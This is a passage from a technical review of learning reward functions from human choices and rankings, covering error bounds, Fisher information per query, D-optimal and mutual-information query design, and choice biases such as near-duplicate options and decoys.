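The bound depends most heavily on γ. The number of queries grows with (1/γ)², and 1/γ is about 10 when LB = 1, 57 when LB = 2 and 22,000 when LB = 5. For trajectories of H steps, with L bounding the features of a single step, the largest gap becomes 2HLB, so 1/γ is already about 22,000 with ten steps and LB = 0.5.

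For the passenger in the first section, the bound is useless. If each of the four features lies between 0 and 1, then L is 2, B is about 5.5 and 1/γ is over three billion. Ignoring C, the bound would require about 7 × 10¹⁹ queries for a typical error of 1 in the reward gaps. The number is this large because the proof treats every query as if its options might differ by the largest gap allowed. The largest gap in the passenger's query was 2.5, and if no gap exceeded that under the true or the fitted weights, 1/γ would be 14.

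### Where the √(d/n) comes from

The proof has three steps and is easiest to follow when λ = 0 and the feature differences span all d dimensions. Let ℓ be the average loss per query, Δ = ŵ − w₀, and Σ the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, and write ‖Δ‖² for ΔᵀΣΔ.

1. **The loss curves upwards.** Its Hessian is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ times the variance of answer i, and every variance is at least γ. At ŵ, the loss therefore lies above its tangent at w₀ by at least (γ/2)‖Δ‖².
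2. **The estimate fits at least as well as the truth.** Since ŵ minimises the loss, ℓ(ŵ) ≤ ℓ(w₀), so the curvature term can't exceed −∇ℓ(w₀)·Δ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that is at most the length of the gradient, measured with Σ⁻¹, times ‖Δ‖. Dividing by ‖Δ‖ shows that the error is at most 2/γ times the length of the gradient at the true weights.
3. **The gradient at the true weights is pure noise.** It is the average of n independent terms, each equal to xᵢ times the difference between a probability and an answer of 0 or 1. These terms have mean zero, and the variance of each answer is at most 1/4. The squared length of the gradient therefore averages at most (1/4n²) times the sum of xᵢᵀΣ⁻¹xᵢ, and that sum is exactly nd. The result is d/(4n).

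The error is therefore of order √(d/n)/γ. A standard inequality for sums of independent noise replaces the average in step 3 with a statement that holds with probability 1 − δ, which adds a log(1/δ) term.

For nonlinear rewards, the λB² in the bound becomes (λ + α₂/γ + α₁α₂B)B², where α₁ and α₂ are the limits on the reward's gradient and second derivative. The added terms are the extra error mentioned in the section on fitting, and they don't shrink with n. Suppose rewards lie between −2 and 2, B is 2, α₁ is 1 and α₂ is only 0.01. The bound then never falls below about 1.5C, however many answers the learner collects.

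For rankings of K trajectories, Zhu and colleagues obtain a similar bound with an extra factor of K⁴ inside the square root and γ = exp(−4LB). Going from two options to four multiplies K⁴ by 16, which makes the bound four times larger. The true error can't grow like this with K, because the learner could keep one pair from each ranking and discard the rest, leaving ordinary Bradley-Terry data. Zhu and colleagues think the proof is loose, and they concentrate on small K.

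### How much one question tells the learner

The Fisher information gives a more useful answer than the bound, at least in a simple case. Suppose all K options have equal rewards and their feature vectors are independent draws from a distribution with covariance matrix S. Each option then has probability 1/K of being chosen. The information in a best-of-K choice is the covariance of the K feature vectors shown, which averages (1 − 1/K)S, or S/2 for a pair.

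For a ranking, the single-feature calculation of the previous section carries over to d features and gives (K − H_K)S, where H_K is again 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. Dividing by S/2 expresses each answer as a number of two-option questions with random options:

| Options | Best-of-K choice | Per trajectory watched | Ranking | Per trajectory watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
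| 3 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 2.33 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.38 | 3.83 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 0.32 | 5.43 | 1.09 |
| 7 | 1.71 | 0.24 | 8.81 | 1.26 |
| 9 | 1.78 | 0.20 | 12.34 | 1.37 |

Under these assumptions, a best-of-K choice is worth at most two pairwise comparisons, however large K is. A ranking is worth more as K grows, and once K is large, each extra option adds nearly two comparisons. A ranking is still worth much less than the number of pairs it implies. For example, a ranking of nine trajectories implies 36 pairs but is worth about 12.

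By these figures, getting a standard error of 0.2 on every weight takes about 50 pairs, 33 best-of-four choices or 13 rankings of four, if the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.

The calculation fails when rewards differ, usually by understating the relative value of larger sets. For a feature unrelated to the reward, a pick with probabilities p₁, …, p_K carries an average information of 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²) about the feature's weight, in units of the feature's variance. For the passenger's three clips this is 0.53, down from 0.67 at equal rewards. Pairs drawn from the same clips drop further, from 0.5 to an average of 0.27, because two of the three pairs compare a good clip with the poor one. The best-of-three choice is therefore worth 2.0 pairs instead of 1.33, and the ranking 2.6 instead of 2.33. With two equally good clips and two hopeless ones, a best-of-four choice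 is worth three random pairs, which exceeds the limit of two.

The options in a query may also resemble each other, for instance because one controller produced them all. Whatever they share cancels out of the choice probabilities, so only the covariance of their differences affects how much the learner gains. The figures for rankings hold only if people make the later picks as carefully as the first. A ranking of four is as informative as 3.83 pairwise comparisons, and the later picks account for 2.33 of these. If the temperature doubled after the first pick, and the learner knew it, the later picks would provide a quarter as much information and the ranking would be as informative as 2.1 pairwise comparisons.

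*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared rankings with best-of-K choices in a driving simulator and a lunar-landing game, using 25 queries and either three or five options. Consistent with the main pattern, the learner converged to the true reward significantly faster with rankings at both sizes, and rankings of three did as well as choices from five. Rankings of three should have done better than choices from five according to the equal-reward figures (2.33 against 1.60), but the options in these tasks did not have equal rewards.

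### Proofs that larger sets help

The K⁴ in Zhu and colleagues' bound is typical of early results. Two 2024 papers on rankings, one by Mukherjee and colleagues and one by Thekumparampil and colleagues, also proved error bounds that get worse as K grows.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, had already found a simple way around the problem, which is to split the K options into ⌊K/2⌋ pairs that don't overlap. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the outcomes of these pairs within one ranking are independent Bradley-Terry answers, so one ranking replaces ⌊K/2⌋ two-option questions. The argument is valid, but the method wastes information. It extracts only two pairs from a ranking of four, which is worth 3.83 in the calculation above, and four pairs from a ranking of nine, which is worth 12.

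Their algorithm needs many answers about the same two trajectories, so it would fill the choice set with copies of both. Wang and colleagues doubt that a person would rank the copies independently, and suspect the benefit comes only from the Plackett-Luce model. If the noise stands for something the features leave out, as in the second interpretation from the first section, all copies of a trajectory share the same noise and the extra answers add no information. An earlier algorithm by Chen and colleagues (2022) doesn't require preferences to come from a reward, but Wang and colleagues point out that it is computationally inefficient even for small problems.

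Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a bound that improves with K without using copies. In each of n rounds, a prompt arrives, the learner chooses up to K responses, and a person ranks them. The learner picks responses about whose rewards it is uncertain. At the end it selects the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt, and the error is the average amount of true reward lost. If every set has K responses, then up to logarithmic factors

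error ≤ order of d/√(Kn), while no method can guarantee better than the order of d/(K√n).

By the upper bound, doubling K halves the number of rounds needed, but the lower bound does not rule out cutting it to a quarter. Lee and colleagues describe the bounds as nearly matching, since they differ by a factor of √K.

A short calculation suggests that the upper bound has the right order. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the covariance matrix for a single pick has a trace of at most 1. The information in n rankings then has a trace of at most n(K − 1), so the total variance of the d estimated weights is at least d²/(n(K − 1)). For large n, the error in the weights is therefore at least about d/√(Kn). The argument is heuristic because it assumes nearly unbiased estimates, but it agrees with the equal-reward case, where the information also grows in proportion to K.

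This upper bound omits a second term, which grows exponentially with the length of the weights but shrinks faster as data accumulates, as 1/n. The second term is d²K⁴exp(6B)/n for the full likelihood and d²exp(6B)/n for split rankings. With d = 5, K = 5 and B = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term exceeds the second only after about 20 million rounds with split rankings and eight trillion with the full likelihood. The theorem therefore establishes how the error behaves when n is very large, and doesn't explain good results after a few hundred rounds.

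### Experiments with simulated rankings

Lee and colleagues did get good results after a few hundred rounds. Their synthetic problem had five features, 100 prompts and 100 possible responses, and they tested K = 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 over 200 rounds. The error fell as K grew. With five options, the average loss of reward at the end was:

| Method | Full likelihood | Split rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Their algorithm | 0.04 | 0.02 |
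| Random sets of five | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Pairs of the current best response and a random one | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| DopeWolfe, designed for a single prompt | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Results with random sets also improved as K grew, so the benefit doesn't depend on choosing the options cleverly. DopeWolfe's results improved too, although its proven bound gets worse with K. This is further evidence that the early bounds were loose.

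The advantage of splitting in the first row is weak evidence that splitting estimates weights better from the same data. The researchers attribute the advantage to the choice of sets. With the full likelihood, their algorithm has to average over possible rankings to decide what to show, and they approximated this average with five random samples.

The error also fell with K when the test was repeated on 5,000 prompts from each of two collections of questions and answers, TREC-DL and NECTAR. The language model Gemma-2B supplied 2,048 features, and a reward model based on Mistral-7B supplied the rankings. The algorithm may show fewer options than the limit if adding another would lower the average uncertainty of the set. It often did so when the limit was high. On NECTAR, which has seven answers per question, it showed 4.8 on average when allowed all seven. On the synthetic problem, it showed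 about 20 when allowed 50.

All of these comparisons hold the number of rounds fixed. In 200 rounds, the simulated labeller ranked 2,000 responses at K = 10 and 400 responses at K = 2, and fatigue did not affect its rankings.

### What a larger question costs the person

People tire, and neither Zhu and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues measured how labellers' time or errors grow with K. Zhu and colleagues cite psychological work on the limits of memory and a recommendation by Saaty and Ozdemir to show no more than seven options. OpenAI's labellers ranked up to nine responses. Lee and colleagues think showing 30 or more options would probably be impractical because of the burden on annotators.

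Without measurements, we can use a simple model to compare the time these questions take. Suppose that watching a clip takes time a and comparing two clips takes time b. To find the best of four, the person watches four clips and makes three comparisons, keeping the winner each time. At equal rewards, this choice is worth 1.5 pairs, which would take three viewings and 1.5 comparisons if asked separately. Separate pairs therefore take less time, whatever a and b are. For the passenger's three clips, where the choice is worth 2.0 pairs, the best-of-three question saves about one viewing and needs the same number of comparisons.

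Rankings do better. A quick way to collect one is to have the person watch one clip at a time and insert it into the order so far, comparing it with the middle clip first. When the clips have equal rewards, ranking four this way takes four viewings and an average of 4.67 comparisons, while getting the same information from separate pairs takes 7.67 viewings and 3.83 comparisons. The ranking therefore takes less time unless a comparison takes more than 4.4 times as long as watching a clip. This assumes that the person remembers the earlier clips well enough not to replay them.

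Sequential ranking fits the Plackett-Luce model only if the person forms one noisy impression of each clip and sorts by it. If every comparison has fresh noise, the final order does not follow the model exactly. The learner should then record the comparisons the person made and fit a Bradley-Terry model to them.

Harder questions may also make people choose less consistently. When the options have equal rewards, multiplying the temperature by T divides the information about w by T². A best-of-four choice therefore loses its advantage over a pair if the larger set raises the temperature by 22%, and a ranking of four loses its advantage at 96%. In the pilot by Basu, Singhal and Dragan, the rationality coefficient differed between two query formats by a factor of 3.5, well above both margins. A designer would learn more from a short trial of each format, with a timer and some repeated questions,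 than from any of the bounds.

### When the choice set is every possible trajectory

As K grows, the choice set eventually contains everything the person could have done. The person no longer needs to see the options and simply demonstrates one. If the environment is deterministic, the softmax model gives trajectory τ the probability

P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / [sum of exp(w·φ(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′ from the same starting state].

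Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008 to learn rewards from demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues treat it as the same estimation problem as best-of-K choice. Both problems have the same convex loss, and its gradient is the expected features minus the observed ones.

Only the computation changes, because five actions and ten steps give nearly ten million trajectories, too many to list for every demonstration. Since the reward adds up over steps, we can compute the softmax denominator backwards from the last step. Let Z(s) be the sum of exponentiated rewards over all ways to continue from state s, with Z = 1 at the end. At each earlier step, Z(s) is the sum over actions of exp(w·φ(s, a)) · Z(s′), where s′ is the state that action a leads to. With 1,000 states, this takes 50,000 terms. Ziebart and colleagues' method similarly computes the expected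 number of visits to each state under the model, which gives the expected features without listing trajectories.

Zhu and colleagues' error bound for this case is proportional to the number of possible trajectories, so here it grows by a factor of almost ten million. They suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairs might improve the bound. The information calculation gives a much better result. At equal rewards, (1 − 1/K)S approaches S, so a demonstration is worth two random pairs. If the features are normally distributed across trajectories and the rewards have a standard deviation of 2, a demonstration is worth about four random pairs for learning the weight of a feature unrelated to the reward. These figures hold only if the demonstrator can produce any of the ten million trajectories and chooses among them as the softmax model assumes.

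## Which K trajectories should the person be shown?

Most of the figures in the previous section assume random options. A designer who picks the options carefully can learn more from each answer. The Fisher information that a best-of-K choice provides about w is the covariance of the options' features under the choice probabilities. A good choice set therefore contains options whose features differ widely and that the person might plausibly pick. But the choice probabilities depend on w, so the best choice set also depends on w, which the learner is still trying to estimate.

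The simplest case has one feature and two options. If the options differ by x in that feature, the information about w is x²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks the better option. A tiny x makes the answer close to a coin flip whatever w is, and a huge x makes it predictable. The information is greatest when the reward gap, wx, is about 2.4, at which the person picks the better option 92% of the time. A designer who believes that w is 1 would set x to 2.4. If w is really 4, the gap is 9.6, and the query yields about a seventieth of the information available from x = 0.6.

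### D-optimal design

With several features the information is a matrix, and one choice set may be better for one weight while another is better for a second. D-optimal design settles this by maximising the log-determinant of the summed information,

log det [I(S₁, w) + I(S₂, w) + … + I(Sₙ, w)].

With plenty of data, the weight vectors that fit the answers well form an ellipsoid around the estimate. Its volume is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant, so maximising the determinant minimises this volume. Changing the units of a feature multiplies the determinant of every design by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which design is chosen. The main alternative, A-optimal design, minimises the sum of the weights' variances, and its choice does depend on units.

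Suppose there are two features, speed and clearance from other cars, and each choice set has three options. For a single set, the determinant is p₁p₂p₃D², where D is twice the area of the triangle the options form when plotted by their features. The table compares three candidates.

| Choice set | (Speed, clearance) of the options | Determinant if w = (0, 0) | Determinant if w = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
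| Narrow | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.037 | 0.015 |
| Wide | (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) | 3.0 | 0.009 |
| Trade-off | (0, 1), (1.5, 0), (0, 3) | 0.33 | 0.125 |

The wide set is by far the best if the person has no preferences, but the worst if the weights are 2 and 1, because the person then picks the fastest option 95% of the time. In the trade-off set, the two best options both have a reward of 3, but one is faster and the other keeps more clearance, so the person's choice helps show how much clearance they would give up for speed. Asking the same question n times multiplies a two-feature determinant by n², so one trade-off query is as informative as 3.8 wide ones or 2.9 narrow ones.

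With K or more features, a single choice set can't give information about every direction of w, so its information matrix has determinant zero. The determinant is therefore only useful for comparing sums of these matrices over several sets. Finding the best n sets is a hard combinatorial problem, so designers usually give each candidate set S a share π(S) of the query budget, where the shares can be any fractions that add up to one. For a fixed w, the log-determinant of the weighted sum of information matrices is concave in these shares.

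### Choosing from fixed lists

Suppose a developer has thousands of prompts, each with K responses, and can afford to have only some of them ranked. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, propose a method for this problem called Dope. They remove the dependence on w by replacing the choice probabilities with a lower bound like Zhu and colleagues', assuming that w and every φ have length at most 1. The algorithm has four steps:

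1. For each list i, compute the differences z between the features of every pair of its options.
2. Find the shares π that maximise log det V, where V is the sum over lists of π(i) times the sum of zzᵀ over the pairs in list i.
3. Draw n lists at random with these shares and have people rank them.
4. Fit w by maximum likelihood, and use it to order the options in every list, including those that nobody ranked.

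The first two steps need no answers, so the developer can send all the queries to labellers at once.

Mukherjee and colleagues also extend a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz from single feature vectors to lists. Under the extended theorem, the shares that maximise log det V also minimise the largest uncertainty of any list, measured by the sum of zᵀV⁻¹z over the list's pairs. At the optimum this largest sum is exactly d, which gives a simple check on a numerical solution. An optimal design never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 lists, so with 36 features, 666 lists are enough even if the developer has millions.

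The gain over random selection can be large when informative lists are rare. Suppose 999 of 1,000 lists compare the same two kinds of response, and the last list compares a third kind with one of them. In 500 queries, uniform sampling uses the last list 0.5 times on average, while the D-optimal design uses it 250 times.

In experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues compared Dope with four other methods: uniform sampling, a D-optimal design on each list's average features, a clustering method, and APO, an earlier algorithm that greedily picks pairs. The table shows how many rankings Dope needed to match the lowest ranking loss reached by the best of the other four.

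| Data | Lists | K | Features | Best alternative | Dope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400 | 4 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar (questions with model answers) | 2,000 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic (pairs of answers) | 2,000 | 2 | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

All the rankings were generated by a Plackett-Luce model, whose weights the researchers first fitted to the recorded preferences for the two real data sets, so the savings depend on people behaving as the model assumes. The synthetic problem also favoured a design that ignores w, because two answers to the same question typically differed in reward by only about 0.8, a gap at which nearly every choice is hard to predict. In the previous subsection's example, where gaps reach 6, Dope would select the wide set.

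### Choosing any K out of N

If the designer can combine any K of N trajectories, the number of candidate sets explodes. With 100 trajectories and K = 10, there are about 17 trillion. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, keep Dope's objective and solve it with a randomised version of the Frank-Wolfe method, an old algorithm for maximising a concave function subject to linear constraints. The standard version works as follows:

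1. Start from any design for which V is invertible.
2. For every candidate set, compute how fast log det V would rise if the set received more of the budget. Up to a constant, this is the sum of zᵀV⁻¹z over the pairs in the set.
3. Take the set with the highest value.
4. Move a fraction α of the budget from the current design to that set, choosing α by a one-dimensional search.
5. Repeat until the objective stops rising.

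The sum in step 2 is large when the options lie far apart in directions that the current design measures poorly. Each round adds at most one new set, so the final design contains few different questions.

Step 2 is impossible with 17 trillion candidates. The randomised version, DopeWolfe, draws a fresh random sample of candidates in each round (100,000 in the largest experiments) and takes the best one. It also computes zᵀV⁻¹z once per round for each of the 4,950 pairs of trajectories, so it can score a set of ten by adding 45 stored numbers. After each move, it updates the inverse of V instead of recomputing it.

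Thekumparampil and colleagues prove that DopeWolfe approaches the optimum, but their bound on the number of rounds grows with the number of candidates divided by the sample size. Here that ratio is about 170 million, so the bound has no practical use. The proof assumes that a round makes no progress unless the sample contains the best set, although other good sets also improve the design. In practice, about 100 rounds were typically enough. With K = 3 and 161,700 candidate sets, 100 rounds took less than three minutes.

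The researchers tested DopeWolfe on three collections of questions and answers, two with 100 answers per question and one with seven. With simulated rankings of two or three answers, DopeWolfe had a lower ranking loss than uniform sampling and two clustering methods at budgets from 100 to 1,000 queries. With the real rankings recorded in two of the collections, it beat uniform sampling at every K they tried. These recorded rankings are fixed, so repeating a query always gives the same ranking, whereas a person's ranking may change. The results depend on the task, since DopeWolfe did worse than random sets in Lee and colleagues' experiment with 100 prompts.

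### Designing policies that generate the options

Both methods need a list of trajectories to choose from. A robot or a generative model may have far too many possible trajectories to list, but the designer can control the policy that produces them, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Schacht and colleagues design K exploration policies, each supplying one option per query. In their main application, a policy builds a prompt for an image generator in six steps, adding a word or phrase at each step, and the user chooses among the resulting images.

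The user chooses after every step, so an episode of H steps yields H choices. In the paper's state-based feedback model, the user compares only the K current states. In its truncated-trajectory model, which the experiments use, the user compares everything produced so far, such as four unfinished prompts rendered as images. The state-based model is mathematically simpler. If features add up over steps, a set of trajectories gives at least a quarter as much approximate information under truncated feedback as under state feedback, so a design made for state feedback is a reasonable substitute for one made for truncated feedback.

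The method relaxes the design problem in three steps:

1. It describes each policy by its visitation probabilities, the chance of being in each state at each step. There are far fewer of these than there are trajectories.
2. It replaces the unknown choice probabilities with 1/K.
3. It averages the information over the states that the K policies might produce, which gives a formula in the visitation probabilities alone.

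The 1/K in the second step does not account for how predictable the answers are when the rewards in a set differ widely. With two options, the information depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first. The average of p(1 − p) is below 1/4 unless p is always 1/2, even though, as Schacht and colleagues point out, a symmetric prior over w makes each option's average choice probability 1/2.

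The third step wrongly treats a policy's draw as independent of itself, so the formula depends only on the average of the K policies. Suppose there are two policies and two states, with feature values 0 and 1. If one policy always produces 0 and the other always produces 1, every query compares different states, and the approximate information is 1/4. If both policies produce 0 or 1 with equal probability, half of the queries show the same state twice and provide no information, so the average is 1/8. The paper's formula gives 1/4 in both cases. It therefore can't favour K different policies over K copies of one policy that mixes them, although Schacht and colleagues describe their objective as rewarding diversity among policies.

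They again use Frank-Wolfe to optimise the formula. Each round solves an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem for each policy, in which the reward for visiting a state is the rate at which more visits would improve the design. The algorithm then mixes the resulting policy into the current one. Their criterion is V-optimality, which minimises the variance of the predicted reward differences between words of the same category, rather than the variance of the weights. The optimisation took around ten minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of about 5,000 words and phrases.

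The paper guarantees that the gap between the formula's value and its best achievable value shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. This guarantee relies on the formula being concave. It does not extend to the information that the queries will actually supply, because the correct average is not concave in general. In the example, swapping the two policies leaves the information at 1/4, but halfway between the two arrangements both policies flip coins and the information falls to 1/8.

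A second theorem bounds the error of the fitted weights by a constant times the inverse of the regularised information matrix. It assumes that the estimate always lies within a distance r < 1 of the true w, measured in the norm defined by the information matrix. The constant is 1/(1 − r)⁴, or 16 for r = 0.5. Without a penalty, the square of the distance between the estimate and w averages about d however many answers there are, so the assumption can hold only with a strong penalty. But the theorem also requires the length of w to be at most 1/√λ, a limit that shrinks as the penalty grows. The experiments with known true weights used λ = 100 and weight vectors of length 1, ten times the limit.

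The main experiment replaced the user with GPT-4.1-mini, which picked the image closest to a given style from four candidates. For each of ten styles, the learner trained on 50 episodes, or 300 choices, and then predicted choices in ten new episodes. It was right 60.4% of the time with the designed policies and 51.1% with random exploration, compared with 25% for guessing. The designed policies did better for seven styles (by up to 28 percentage points, for cyberpunk) and worse for three (by 23 points for forest). Given this variation, the average advantage could be due to chance (paired t-test across the ten styles, p ≈ 0.11). In the experiments with known weights, the learner recovered the weights faster with designed queries than with random ones for all three styles tried. The only evidence from people is a set of example images from one participant.

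A variant trains four copies of GPT-2 to write the prompts. It computes the covariance of the options it has sampled, which avoids the error in the averaging step but makes the problem non-convex. Training reduced the average cosine similarity between prompts from 0.19 to 0.14. Schacht and colleagues do not report whether this improved the learned weights.

### Relying on an early estimate

The designs above avoid needing w by treating all options as about equally likely. A plug-in design instead estimates w from some initial answers and computes the Fisher information as if the estimate were correct. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on their synthetic problem with K = 2 and 500 queries. The plug-in designs used Dope's shares for the first 100 to 400 queries, then switched to shares based on the estimate of w.

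| Design | Maximum prediction error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in after 100 queries | 100.4 | 0.142 |
| Plug-in after 200 | 65.8 | 0.114 |
| Plug-in after 300 | 30.5 | 0.103 |
| Plug-in after 400 | 19.8 | 0.104 |
| Dope throughout | 15.8 | 0.107 |
| Design using the true w | 9.2 | 0.092 |

Knowing w would have cut the maximum prediction error by more than 40%, but relying on a poor estimate made it over six times as large as Dope's. This is probably because 100 pairwise answers are too few to estimate 36 weights well. A fit to so little data tends to overstate the differences in reward, so the design uses its remaining queries on options that only appear to be close rivals and neglects others whose ranking is less certain than the fit implies. The final fit uses all 500 answers, but it can't make up for the comparisons the design left out.

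Switching later was much safer, and after 300 or 400 queries the plug-in designs ordered the options about as well as Dope. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the extra complexity isn't worth it. They note that one published plug-in algorithm uses at least 6,536 rounds for its initial estimate on a problem with three features. Schacht and colleagues suggest updating the estimate and the policies after each batch of answers. Later batches could then correct an early mistake if the queries still cover the neglected directions.

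### Volume removal and mutual information

Robotics researchers usually keep a posterior distribution over w, which can also guide the choice of each new query. This uses the available information about w without relying on a single estimate.

Sadigh and colleagues (2017) chose queries by volume removal. When the learner multiplies the posterior by the likelihood of an answer, the total probability shrinks, before rescaling, from 1 to the average of P(answer | w) over the current posterior. The difference is the volume removed. The learner chooses the query that maximises the volume removed by the least helpful answer:

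minimum over answers of [1 − average over w of P(answer | w)].

With noiseless answers and a uniform prior, this means cutting the set of remaining weight vectors in half with each pairwise question. With noisy answers, the objective has a flaw. The average probabilities of the K possible answers add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/K or more, and no query can guarantee removing more than 1 − 1/K. A query with K identical trajectories reaches this maximum, because every answer has probability 1/K whatever w is. It shrinks all weight vectors by the same factor, and rescaling restores the posterior exactly as it was. Bıyık and colleagues pointed out this problem in *Asking Easy Questions* and replaced volume removal with the mutual information between the answer and w:

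H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w),

where H is the entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is high when the learner can't predict the answer. The second is high when even someone who knew w couldn't predict it, because the options are too similar for the person to choose consistently. Identical options maximise both terms, which then cancel.

Suppose the learner considers two weight vectors, u and v, equally likely and can ask one of four pairwise questions:

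| Question | P(first option) under u | Under v | Guaranteed volume removed | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical options | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nearly identical options | 60% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Clear disagreement | 90% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Uneven disagreement | 90% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Volume removal gives the first three questions the same score and ranks the last one below a question that reveals nothing. Mutual information is highest for the question with the clear disagreement, which is also easier for the person to answer. Volume removal can still work in practice, because a numerical search may stop at a local optimum with distinct options, or the designer may restrict the search to a list of clearly different trajectories.

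To choose a query by mutual information, the learner:

1. draws M weight vectors from the posterior;
2. computes the probability of every answer to every candidate query under each of them;
3. averages these to get the two entropies, and asks the query with the largest difference;
4. updates the posterior with the answer and starts again.

With 1,000 candidate queries, three options and 100 weight vectors, step 2 computes 300,000 probabilities. Rankings require more computation because five trajectories can be ranked in 120 ways. The learner can stop once the best remaining query is worth less than the effort of answering it, a rule that Bıyık and colleagues also propose. In their simulations and user study, choosing queries by mutual information led to easier questions and faster reward learning than volume removal did.

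Once the posterior is narrow and roughly normal, the mutual information of a query is about half the increase it produces in the log-determinant. At that stage, the Bayesian method amounts to D-optimal design one query at a time. The two methods differ most at the start, when the posterior is wide. A plug-in design then relies on a single estimate of the weights, while the mutual information criterion gives higher scores to queries for which plausible weight vectors predict different answers.

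Choosing queries with the posterior protects only against uncertainty that the model includes. If the person answers less consistently than the assumed temperature implies, the posterior narrows too fast, and the queries can leave a direction under-tested, just as in a bad plug-in design. If the features omit something that affects the person's choices, the rule for selecting queries also influences which wrong weights are learned. Mixing in some randomly chosen queries makes learning slightly less efficient but gives the designer answers on which to test the fitted model.

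## When do people not choose as the softmax model says?

In the section on pairwise comparisons, adding a near copy of one clip biased the estimate from best-of-three choices by 0.69. The same bias can affect a feature's weight. Suppose two clips show a car passing an obstacle on the left, along nearly the same line, and a third shows it passing on the right. A passenger who likes the two sides equally picks the right-hand clip half the time and each left-hand clip a quarter of the time. A softmax whose only feature is 1 for passing on the right and 0 for passing on the left gives the right-hand clip a probability of eʷ/(eʷ + 2), where w is the feature's weight. This equals one half when w = ln 2, or 0.69, so the fitted weight favors the right even though the passenger has no preference. Questions with only two clips, one from each side, give the correct weight of 0.

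The size of the bonus depends on how many copies the designer included. With four clips on the left, it would be ln 4, or 1.39, and with two on the right and one on the left, it would be −0.69. If proximity had a weight of −4, as in the first section, a bonus of 0.69 would make a planner accept 0.17 more units of proximity to pass on the right.

In what economists call the red-bus/blue-bus problem, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking the bus, and the bus company paints half its buses a new colour. The commuter still drives on half of all trips, but a softmax that counts red and blue buses as separate options predicts that driving falls to a third.

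The softmax model assumes that the noise is independent across clips. The two left-hand clips break this assumption because they share nearly everything that the features leave out. If their noise were independent, the passenger would pick the right-hand clip a third of the time, and the fitted weight would be correct.

### Counting similar options together

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that this problem is normal for trajectories, because a continuous space of motions always contains many near copies of some motions and few of others. Their model, LESS, divides each option's exponentiated reward by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

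P(τᵢ | S) is proportional to exp(rᵢ)/Dᵢ, where Dᵢ = sum over j in S of exp(−‖φ(τᵢ) − φ(τⱼ)‖²/2σ²).

An option with no close neighbours has D = 1. Two identical clips each have D = 2, so together they count as one option, and the passenger's probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 without a bonus for the right-hand clip. The bandwidth σ sets how close two clips must be to count as similar. If the left-hand clips lie one σ apart, LESS predicts that a person who likes all three clips equally picks the right-hand one 45% of the time.

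Dividing by Dᵢ is the same as subtracting log Dᵢ from the reward. For a fixed σ this offset doesn't depend on w, so the loss for best-of-K choices stays convex, and the fitting algorithm needs only one extra subtraction per option. The similarity can also depend on features that don't affect the reward, such as which side the car passes on.

Bobu and colleagues choose the σ with which a density estimate best fits a sample of trajectories. The formula they print includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, so the fit improves without limit as σ shrinks to zero. At σ = 0, LESS reduces to the softmax model. Leaving out the self-similarity term, as is common in density estimation, avoids this problem.

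In an experiment comparing LESS with the softmax model, 77 people recruited online chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group of 40 saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% picked the left. The other 37 people saw two more good paths on the right. The softmax model predicts that the left path's share would fall to 23%, while LESS predicts no change. The actual share was 41%, which differed significantly from the softmax prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). The test treats the 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicted.

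The evidence on learning rewards is weaker and comes from demonstrations instead of K-way queries. In simulations, each model inferred the reward better when it had also generated the behaviour. In a study of 12 people guiding a robot arm, the researchers tested how much the inferred reward changed with the alternative trajectories they sampled for the denominator. For single demonstrations of a task that involved avoiding a laptop, LESS was more stable than the softmax model with 10, 30 or 100 sampled alternatives and no different with 300 or 1,000. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the softmax model was more stable. The participants' true rewards were unknown, so these tests couldn't show which model was more accurate.

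### Decoys

A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of its rivals but not clearly worse than another. Suppose clip A is fast, clip B keeps more clearance, and a passenger picks each half the time. The designer then adds a decoy, clip D, which is as slow as B and keeps slightly less clearance. The marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that adding a decoy draws people towards the option that beats it. The passenger might now pick B 55% of the time, A 40% and D 5%.

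B's rise from 50% to 55% violates IIA, and correlated noise can't explain it either. Whatever the distribution of the noise, an option with the highest noisy utility in a large set also has the highest in any smaller set that contains it, so adding an option can never raise another's share. LESS moves the prediction in the wrong direction. If D's reward is 2 lower than B's and their similarity is 0.6, LESS lowers B's share to 37% and raises A's to 58%.

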